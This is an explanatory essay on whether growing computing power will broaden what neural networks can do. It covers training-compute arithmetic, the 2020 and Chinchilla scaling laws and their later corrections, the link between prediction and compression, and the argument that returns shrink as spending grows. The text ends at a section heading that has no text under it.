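# Growth in computing power and whether it will broaden what neural networks can achieve

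## How computing power is used to build and run a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote for each case. Neural networks now translate languages, recognise faces, write software and prove theorems. Building one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the machines that do this arithmetic have become far faster and more numerous since the first networks of the 1950s. This growth underlies an old argument that neural networks will be able to do a widening range of things as hardware speeds up and programming improves. One opposing view is that each further increase in computing power improves networks less than the last, until the increases are no longer worth their price. Another is that networks of the present kind lack something essential that no amount of arithmetic will supply. To judge between these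 views, it helps to know what the arithmetic is for and how people count it.

### What happens in training

A neural network works on numbers, so the program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers stored in the network, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The stored numbers, called parameters or weights, contain whatever the network has learned. A language model's last layer produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which estimates how likely that token is to come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in its experiments.

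The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves the parameters in steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of text, computes the model's predictions for it and measures how wrong they were. It then uses a calculation called backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. Finally, it adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Kaplan and colleagues typically used about half a million tokens per step and 250,000 steps.

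The loss measures the model's error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The program gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability the model assigned to the token that follows, "chocolate". It takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for the other tokens, and averages the results. In an invented example, the model assigns a probability of 2% to "really" after "I", 25% to "like" after "I really", and 5% to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 3.91, 1.39 and 3.00, so the loss is 2.76. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 10%, the loss falls to 2.53.

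A model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of zero. No model achieves this on real text, because more than one next token is often plausible. Someone who really likes something might just as well have named coffee. Researchers also quote the perplexity, which is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 16, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, uses them interchangeably in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The average gives every token equal weight, so a poor guess at "the" adds as much to the loss as an equally poor guess at the last digit of a sum.

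### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers of the kind computers use in training. The total that goes into training a model is its training compute. For a standard language model Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule that the whole field now uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

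*CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, shows where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the program uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward calculation takes about twice as many, or another 4, because it has to work out how both the parameters and each layer's inputs affect the error.

Take Chinchilla, a model that the AI company DeepMind built in 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave it 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

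6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.63 × 10^23 training operations for Chinchilla, which is close to the rule's estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the rule with an operation-by-operation count for six smaller models. The full count ranged from 1% below the rule's estimate to 10% above it.

Comparing a figure like 10^23 with the speed of a chip shows how large it is. The V100, a chip that many laboratories used around 2020, can do at most 125 trillion operations a second in the number format usual for training, and large training runs typically use their chips at 30 to 50% of peak speed, according to *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. At 30%, one V100 would need almost 500 years to train Chinchilla, and a thousand would need half a year.

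The rule assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token, but many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which the program sends each token through only a few parts of the network. For these models, only the parameters in the active parts count. The rule also omits attention, the operation that lets the processing of one token draw on the tokens before it. Attention requires more computation per token as passages get longer. A bigger practical problem is that companies often keep secret how many parameters and tokens they used. Epoch AI then estimates the computing power from the number of chips, the length of the run and a guess at how busy the chips were. For OpenAI's GPT-4 it had only secondhand reports, and it says such estimates may be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction. Trend lines for training compute include both well-documented figures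 and guesses.

### Where the computing power goes

The rule above describes pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways of using what this stage produces.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, often ones with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems. Training then shifts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. By the same arithmetic as before, writing an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and learning from it takes another 6, plus the computation for any second model that does the scoring. The work is also harder to spread over many chips than pretraining, where all the tokens of a passage can go through the network together. The model has to write an attempt one token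 at a time, and the pass for each new token cannot begin until the previous one ends, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains.

Inference, the use of the finished model, takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with about 6 in pretraining, because the parameters are no longer being adjusted. A model of Chinchilla's size therefore uses 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 7 × 10^13 for an answer of 500 tokens. If the model first reasons through 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much. Each answer takes far less compute than training, but inference overtakes pretraining in total once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens.

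How large a model a company should build depends partly on how much the model will be used. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as the computing budget for training grows, parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that expects heavy use may do better to train a smaller network for longer, because each answer will then take less computing power.

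According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a job. This division is probably too neat, but it explains why pretraining loss is an incomplete guide to ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed pretraining loss, their scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models.

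### More hardware, better programming, and two senses of "more"

There are two ways to get a better model. One is to use more computation, through more chips, faster chips or a longer training run. The other is to get more out of the same computation by improving the network's design, the training procedure or the choice of data. DeepMind took the second approach with Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute, but made the network a quarter the size and used more than four times as much text, and the result was a clearly better model.

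Compute efficiency is the name for this: how little computing work a given result needs. To put both kinds of gain on one scale, researchers multiply them. Effective compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it, is training compute times the gain in compute efficiency since some chosen starting date. If a laboratory spends ten times as many FLOP as it did three years ago, and its methods now need only a fifth of the work for the same result, its effective compute has grown fiftyfold. (Code that keeps chips busier is a separate matter. It yields more FLOP from the same chip, so it raises training compute itself.)

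The multiplication is valid only if a better method helps equally at every scale, and some methods don't. Epoch AI cites experiments in which replacing an older network design with the one now standard reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 6 in small runs and a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. Some of the gains that seem to come from better methods may therefore depend on having more hardware.

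"Achieving more" is also ambiguous. A model may do familiar tasks better, which is a gain in depth, or it may do kinds of task that earlier models could not do at all, which is a gain in breadth. The old argument is about breadth, but most measurements are of depth, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing models such as Chinchilla and Gopher. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects from astronomy to professional law, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in 2 and did worse in 4, among them college mathematics and formal logic. These results are better evidence of depth than of breadth, because every subject is tested with multiple-choice questions, and in most subjects Gopher could already answer a good share of them.

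Measuring depth takes only a test and two scores, but measuring breadth requires a list of every kind of task, which nobody has. It is unclear where one kind ends and the next begins. For example, translating Welsh may or may not count as a new ability for a model that can already translate Irish. Tests also tend to cover work that is easy to mark, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI therefore worries that measured progress may be faster than progress on other work, though it thinks the effect is modest. The two summary measures now in common use can both rise while the list of things a model can do stays the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index places many benchmarks on one scale of difficulty and gives each model a single score. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it.

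### From the perceptron to the large language models

Early research on neural networks stalled because there was no good way to train networks with several adjustable layers, and a faster computer would have been little use without a training procedure to run. In 1958 the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt publicly presented the perceptron, an electronic network for recognising images such as letters. Only one of its layers had adjustable weights. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a short history from the Computer History Museum, recounts that researchers needed more such layers but could not train them well, and that most of the field had given up on the idea by the early 1970s. A mathematical proof of the perceptron's limits had hastened the retreat, according to MIT Technology Review.

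In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks of several layers, and Yann LeCun soon used it to read handwritten numbers. But networks could not consistently beat rival methods for another quarter of a century, and many researchers decided that training deep networks from random starting weights was too hard. That period ended in 2012 with *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. In a prologue to the paper's 2017 reprint, they argue that those researchers were wrong and attribute the delay to a shortage of labelled data and computation.

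Both shortages eased for reasons that had little to do with neural networks. Fei-Fei Li's group, first at Princeton and then at Stanford, built ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million photographs that online workers had labelled by hand. The group was hardly thinking about neural networks at the time, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Meanwhile, the chip company NVIDIA had made its graphics processors programmable for other purposes. Drawing a three-dimensional scene and training a neural network both mainly require large numbers of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel.

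Alex Krizhevsky trained the 2012 network AlexNet on two graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. The network had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on 1.2 million images. In the annual ImageNet contest, its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Two earlier efforts in Hsu's history suggest that the 2012 network's success took both graphics chips and a large collection of images. In 2011 a Swiss group trained a similar network on graphics chips and won four contests, but the image collections were smaller and the field took little notice. In the first two years of the ImageNet contest, entrants had the data but used other methods, and by the end of that period even the best were making only marginal gains. Programming also deserves more credit than the prologue gives it. The 2012 paper describes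 a simpler function between layers that made training several times faster, and without it the team could not have experimented with networks that large. Still, the team wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

Language models can train on almost anything people have written, without the human labels that pictures had needed, because they learn to predict the next word, which is already in the text. Older language models made poor use of parallel chips because they read a passage one token after another. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, processes the whole passage at once during training. Epoch AI estimates that training the original transformer took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Three years later, training OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took 3.14 ×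 10^23 FLOP, about 45,000 times as much.

Once the design was settled, the obstacle was hardware and the money to pay for it, and laboratories spent what they had on ever larger networks. By early 2022 the largest network of the standard design had 530 billion parameters but had trained on slightly less text than GPT-3. The Chinchilla experiment showed that the largest networks had been trained on far too little text for their size.

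## The case that more computing power widens what networks can do

The laboratories that built ever larger networks in 2020 and 2021 were acting on an argument. The Chinchilla experiment showed that they had divided their computing budgets badly, but it left the argument itself standing. Older versions, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison of computers with the brain, relied mainly on the speed of hardware. The version that people defend today has four premises and a conclusion:

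1. General learning methods give better results when they have more computing power. For this to hold, the methods must be able to use extra computation without soon reaching a ceiling, and there must be enough data to learn from.
2. The improvement is regular. For this to hold, a trend measured on small networks has to continue on networks larger than anyone has yet built.
3. Predicting varied data well requires many different skills. For this to hold, the data must contain traces of those skills, and training must produce the skills themselves and not a set of shortcuts that predict almost as well.
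4. Computing power and programming keep improving. This takes chips, electricity and money, and a continuing supply of better methods.
5. Therefore the range of things that networks can do keeps widening.

Only the premise about varied data concerns breadth. The others could all be true of a network that only played chess, which would get better at chess without gaining other abilities.

### General methods and "The Bitter Lesson"

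The best-known defence of general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, looks back over 70 years of AI research and argues that researchers mostly work as if their computing power will stay fixed. If it did, the obvious way to improve a program would be to build human knowledge into it. But computation gets exponentially cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more of it becomes available. Methods that can use the extra computation then overtake those built on human knowledge. Sutton concludes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

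The essay's first case is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to program in an understanding of the game, and they dismissed the result as brute force. Go followed the same course twenty years later, though the successful programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Neural networks have since used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and neural networks with far less built in now do better.

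These cases are good evidence that computation beats hand-written knowledge within a field. They are weaker evidence about breadth, because the chess program could only play chess and the speech recognisers could only transcribe speech. Only the two methods, search and learning, carried over from field to field. Sutton does argue for breadth, though, on the grounds that our ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents are endlessly complex, so nobody will ever finish programming them in by hand. A system that covers them all therefore has to find them by a general method.

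Sutton's essay uses successes chosen in hindsight and leaves out methods that had plenty of computation and still failed. Each of its fields also had a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correct transcript. The essay gives little attention to programming. Sutton writes that progress came when computation was available and "a means was found to put it to good use", but researchers took decades to find the means of training networks with many layers. Even the vision networks in the essay have convolution built in, which draws on the human knowledge that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. The narrower lesson that survives these objections is that methods that can use more computation tend to win once somebody has found them.

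Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives programming a smaller role. OpenAI became convinced of the value of scale around 2017, after larger computers had consistently improved robots, language models, and programs that learned by playing against themselves, all in separate projects. It then sought much more computing power than it had planned for. Pachocki regards the new algorithms since then "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling" and observes that methods tend to progress where computing power is available. This view comes from a company that has based its strategy on the idea, and the correlation could also arise because laboratories with the best methods attract the most money for chips. Pachocki also concedes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to score, so the range of what networks can do may grow unevenly.

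### The scaling laws of 2020

"The Bitter Lesson" contains no numbers, but Kaplan and colleagues supplied some a year later. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and also varied the number and width of the layers. Their counts exclude the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers, because the results followed a more consistent trend without them. The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts that earned at least three points.

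The loss followed a power law in parameters, in training tokens and in training compute. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, wherever one starts. For a network of N parameters with ample text, the law was

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is 0.95. The laws for tokens and compute have the same form with other exponents:

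| What grows | Exponent | Loss after doubling, as a share of the old loss | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% | 84% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 94% | 80% |
| Training compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 97% | 89% |

The loss followed a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, over six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute. The layout of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of text, including books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on web pages by a roughly constant amount, so it fell as the loss on web pages fell. This is modest evidence that the gains were broad, since a model that had learned only patterns specific to web pages would have improved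 less on books.

The formula cannot hold forever, because its predicted loss approaches zero as N grows, and real text is never perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend had to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of this at the largest sizes they tried.

They also found that larger networks learned more from each token, so it seemed best to build a very large network and stop training well before it had finished improving. By their estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its network about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. This advice was behind the race to train larger networks on roughly the same 300 billion tokens.

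### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to study the same question, training over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. First, they trained each size of network for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the network within each to find the one with the lowest loss. Loss was higher for networks too small to learn much and for those too large to be trained on enough text within the budget. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses. All three methods supported increasing parameters and text in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, both should roughly triple.

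Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally shrink it during a run, and the last small steps lower the loss noticeably. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all runs and measured the losses for shorter runs partway through that schedule, while the steps were still large. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with their own schedule. Small computing budgets allow only short runs, so the best network for a small budget came out too small, and the best size appeared to grow more steeply with the budget than it does. Most of Kaplan's networks were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and the trend bends slightly as networks grow.

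In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then removed the discrepancy step by step. They found that shrinking the learning rate was not essential to resolving it, contrary to the earlier explanation. Instead, Kaplan's team had left the last layer's computation out of its count, used too long a warm-up at the start of training for small networks, and not tuned the training settings separately for each network size. These details seemed harmless in small experiments, but they distorted a trend that laboratories then followed when building networks hundreds of times larger.

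The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their losses is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the limited size of the network, and the third is the loss due to limited training. Together they make up the reducible loss, the part that more computing power can remove. Gopher, the larger model that Chinchilla replaced, makes a useful comparison:

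| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla: 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.81 |

Making Gopher larger would have reduced its loss very little, because nearly all of its reducible loss came from training on too little text. The last model uses 100 times Chinchilla's training compute, which halves the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by only about 6%.

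The constant, 1.69, represents the loss of an ideal predictor that knew the true probability of every possible next token. Even this predictor would often be wrong. The constant depends on the collection of text and how it is split into tokens, so it is not a universal limit. No one has observed this loss. It comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the largest model in the experiment, and a small change in the curve can change it.

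The fit did turn out to be wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, recovered the individual results from one of the original paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. The published version matched the points poorly. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The original team traced the fault to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected formula is approximately

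L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.35 + 2085 / D^0.37

Correcting the fit strengthened the advice on budgets. With the faulty fit, the best network for Gopher's budget had 40 billion parameters, which implies about 60 tokens per parameter, three times the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods. But it also has a higher constant, so less remains to be gained. The estimate of Chinchilla's reducible loss falls from 0.25 in the published formula to 0.16, and the estimate for a model with ten times as much of everything falls from 0.12 to 0.07.

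Either formula can be reduced to a law about compute alone. If a laboratory always divides its budget optimally, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^κ, where C is training compute and κ is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum. Lu (2026) calls this a ratio law in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. It gives the change in loss each time compute is multiplied, but not the level of ability at any amount of compute. With the published exponents, κ is about 0.15, so each hundredfold increase in compute halves the remaining reducible loss. Improvement is regular in this sense, but the law does not show whether each halving is worth its price.

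It is less clear how far to trust this regularity. Chinchilla is the best evidence for it, because DeepMind used small runs to predict the right balance of model size and training data, then trained a model with almost 200 times the compute of the largest of its nine fixed budgets, and that model beat Gopher as expected. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local description and not a theorem, since the slope can change from one range of sizes to another. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of fitting curves that are too constrained. The 2020 and 2022 laws each fit their own experiments well, but they implied different choices for the next model.

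### Prediction as compression

The falling loss established so far is only a drop in average error. The argument that the range of abilities also widens relies on an old link between prediction and compression (storing a text in as little space as possible).

Imagine that two computers hold copies of the same language model, and one of them has to send the other a text. At each point both can calculate the probability of every possible next token. They can therefore agree on short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) describes the standard way of doing this, arithmetic coding, which spends about −log2(p) bits on a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with a probability of one in four costs 2 bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 costs 10. The average cost per token is the loss divided by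 0.693, a factor that only converts natural logarithms to logarithms of base 2. At Chinchilla's calculated loss of 1.94 the cost is 2.8 bits per token. If all the tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally likely, each would cost nearly 16. Lowering the loss and shortening the message are the same task, and the constant in the formula is the length below which no code can go. (The count leaves out the model itself, which both computers must already have.)

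Pachocki makes the boldest claim for this process, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. We can expect breadth from a compressor because a short description of varied data has to exploit whatever produced the data. For example, there are a trillion pairs of whole numbers below a million, so a network of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters, could not store the sum of every pair. A procedure for addition takes up much less room and also works on pairs that never appeared in training. Similarly, a grasp of French grammar makes a page of French easier to predict, as do the rules of chess and some idea of a good move for the record of a chess game. Training pushes the network to learn all of these at once, although no programmer listed them.

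However, a network can lower its loss on a task without learning the underlying skill. It might learn that the sum of two even numbers ends in an even digit, which halves the number of candidates for the last digit without any addition. Rare skills also have very little effect on the average loss. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the network's loss on these tokens falls from 5 to zero, the overall loss drops by 0.00005. How far better prediction broadens what a network can do depends on whether training reliably picks up gains that small or uses the network's capacity for something more common.

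Pachocki's evidence that lower perplexity brings new abilities is historical. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, describes his view that falling perplexity has been a reliable sign of new abilities for years, including in the loss figures that OpenAI published with his essay. He expects more abilities to appear as the loss falls further, but does not know which. This prediction is weaker than a scaling law's because a forecast of unspecified abilities is hard to refute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the measure useful but objects that it covers only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture. For example, reasoning at length before answering has made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. The compression argument is about what a network learns in pretraining,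 so gains from later stages need a separate explanation.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

Researchers have known since 2020 that the loss follows a power law, at least approximately, but they still disagree about why. The disagreement matters for how broad networks' abilities will become, because only some of the explanations imply that a falling loss brings new skills.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the popular idea that the power law is already in the data. Word frequencies follow a power law known as Zipf's law: the second most common word in a large body of text appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that the many separate skills used to predict text are distributed similarly, with some needed in almost every sentence and others in one sentence in a million.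 In their account, a network learns the more common skills first because they lower the loss most.

Suppose the skill in position k on the list is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34, and each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss every time it is needed. For a network that has learned the first n skills, the loss from missing skills is proportional to the sum of their frequencies, which is proportional to 1/n^0.34. If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so this loss is proportional to 1/N^0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula.

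On this account, a network with ten times the parameters has ten times as many skills, even though the part of its loss caused by limited size falls only by a factor of 2.2. The new skills are rarely needed, so each barely affects the average loss. This would explain how the range of abilities could grow quickly while the loss falls slowly. It would also explain why the loss curve is smooth even if individual skills appear suddenly, since the curve adds up many small steps. However, a larger network only gets further down the same list of skills, all of which come from the data, so this theory gives no reason to expect an ability that leaves no trace in text.

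The theory also predicts how loss depends on the amount of training text, D. If a network has to encounter a skill some minimum number of times before learning it, then more text lets it learn rarer skills, and the loss from limited text should be proportional to 1/D^0.25. The exponent is 0.28 in the published Chinchilla fit, close to the predicted 0.25, but 0.37 in the corrected fit. The theory's other simplifications, such as the assumption that all skills are equally hard and independent of one another, could explain the gap. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also cautions that it is unclear how well the simplified settings of such theories represent natural language.

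*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists further candidate explanations for why error falls as networks grow. In the geometric one, each piece of data is a point in a space, and the points vary in d independent directions. A network that approximates the right answers region by region needs 2^d times as many regions to make each region half as wide. Error therefore falls as a power law as the network grows, and it falls slowly when d is large. More parameters then add finer detail everywhere, which is closer to improving what the network already does than to widening what it can do. Another candidate is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has numbers to hold them separately. The features overlap and interfere, and a wider layer reduces the interference.

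Newer theories place the cause in the network itself. The last step of a language model, called the softmax, converts the scores for all the tokens into probabilities. As the probability of the right token approaches 100%, the correction that training makes in response to each example shrinks towards zero, so learning slows. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) argues that this slowdown alone produces a power law, with an exponent of one third, even when the data contain no power law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) combines this power law with two more rules, that one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the width of the layers and another to their number. It finds that losses from Chinchilla's experiments and from Pythia, a family of openly available models, fit all three.

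The combination's predictions can be compared with the Chinchilla formula. The number of parameters, N, grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. If width and number of layers grow in proportion, the loss from limited size should therefore be proportional to 1/N^0.33, and the loss from limited training to 1/D^0.33, where D is the amount of training data. The corrected Chinchilla exponents are 0.35 and 0.37, closer to these values than to those of the skills theory. Two exponents from one set of experiments can't settle the question, but they are evidence against the view that the power law directly reflects skills.

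If the softmax account is right, improvement is regular for a reason that applies to almost any language model and almost any text, which makes it safer to extrapolate. But the smooth curve would no longer be evidence that networks are learning a list of skills one after another, so the case for breadth would have to rest on tests of what the models can do. The two explanations may also be compatible, since learning could slow down within each of many separate skills in the way the softmax theory describes.

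### Hardware and programming over time

A scaling law relates loss to compute but not to time, so a prediction that networks will improve also depends on compute continuing to grow. Lu works out what that growth requires. If a laboratory spends the same amount of energy on computing every year and its efficiency never changes, after ten further years it has accumulated 11 times the compute of the first year. If its efficiency instead doubles every 16 months, the total is about 350 times the first year's. One estimate found that methods for an image-recognition task improved at that rate between 2012 and 2019. With the exponents of the published Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss falls to 69% of its starting value in the first case and to 41% in the second.

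Lu breaks efficiency down into the chips, the number formats they calculate in, the design of the network, and the software that keeps thousands of chips busy together. Gains in these four multiply, so total efficiency can keep growing when one slows down if the others speed up. Better chips no longer provide the whole gain, so more of it now has to come from the other three.

Lu draws a comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. No law of physics required this pace, which lasted partly because the whole industry expected it and organised its investment around it. AI has no such agreed pace, and the available measurements differ widely. For example, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on the MMLU exam fell by a factor of more than 280 in two years, or about four doublings a year, compared with 0.75 for the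 image-recognition methods. Lu points out that the two figures measure different things, and neither shows how long its trend will last. How long the trends last depends partly on the other premises, because companies will pay for further doublings only while they expect a lower loss to bring useful abilities.

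## The case that returns shrink as spending grows

People who hold the second view can accept that neural networks predict steadily better as they grow, as the scaling laws describe. But they point out that each equal step along the horizontal axis of the scaling curves represents ten times as much computing power. If every gain costs a multiple of the last one, companies will at some point decline to pay for the next, and the range of things networks can do will stop widening even though the scaling laws still hold.

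### What it costs to halve the loss

AI has improved remarkably fast, yet the laws behind the improvement describe very poor returns. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the scaling paradox. He starts from the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, in which loss is proportional to 1/C^0.050, where C is training compute. Because 1/0.050 is 20, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem manageable when the computation it requires grows as a power of what they ask for, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

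The 2020 law has no floor, so it is not the best basis for the calculation. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because the constant alone is 1.69. It makes more sense to ask what it costs to halve the reducible loss. Lu gives the compute needed to reach a target loss as proportional to

(target loss − constant)^(−1/κ)

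where κ is about 0.154 with the published exponents. Halving the bracket multiplies the compute by 2^(1/0.154), or about 90. (With the corrected fit, κ is about 0.18 and the factor is 47.) The table starts from Chinchilla and uses the published formula. The last column supposes, purely for illustration, that Chinchilla's training run cost $1 million and that chips and methods never improve.

| Halvings | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Cost of the run |
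|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.25 | 1.94 | $1 million |
| One | 5.3 × 10^25 | 0.12 | 1.81 | $90 million |
| Two | 4.8 × 10^27 | 0.06 | 1.75 | $8 billion |
| Three | 4.3 × 10^29 | 0.03 | 1.72 | $730 billion |

The third halving costs 90 times as much as the second and lowers the loss by half as much.

Ord finds the same pattern, or a worse one, in test scores. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose in a straight line against compute plotted on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Compute requirements that grow this way are typical of brute force, where a program tries one possibility after another.

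Ord argues that better methods help less than they seem to. In early 2025, when Ord was writing, Epoch AI estimated that each year the compute used for leading models grew fourfold, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Ord objects that dividing every compute requirement by three leaves the curve as steep as before. Later work has weakened this part of the argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that much of the progress in methods has changed the curve's exponent, so that it helps large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI's experiments with the older network design are consistent with those findings.

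Even with a fixed exponent, the two growth rates together multiply effective compute by 12 a year, and at that pace a ninetyfold increase takes less than two years. The paradox is therefore more about cost than speed. Ord's explanation is that the laboratories kept spending because they had started from a very low level. A large company could still afford a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and a system that could do half of all human work would be worth far more than that run cost. Income might also grow faster than cost, in which case the income from each model could fund the next.

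Whether halving the loss justifies the spending depends on the abilities gained. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. The formula implies that each step removed roughly half the reducible loss, and users noticed a large difference each time. An optimist can say that small falls in loss brought large gains in ability. Ord replies that in any other field we would expect to notice something after multiplying the resources by 70. The optimist's case is stronger if, as one theory holds, networks learn skills in order of how often text requires them, because returns would then shrink much more slowly in breadth of skills than in loss.

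### Two early estimates and what happened next

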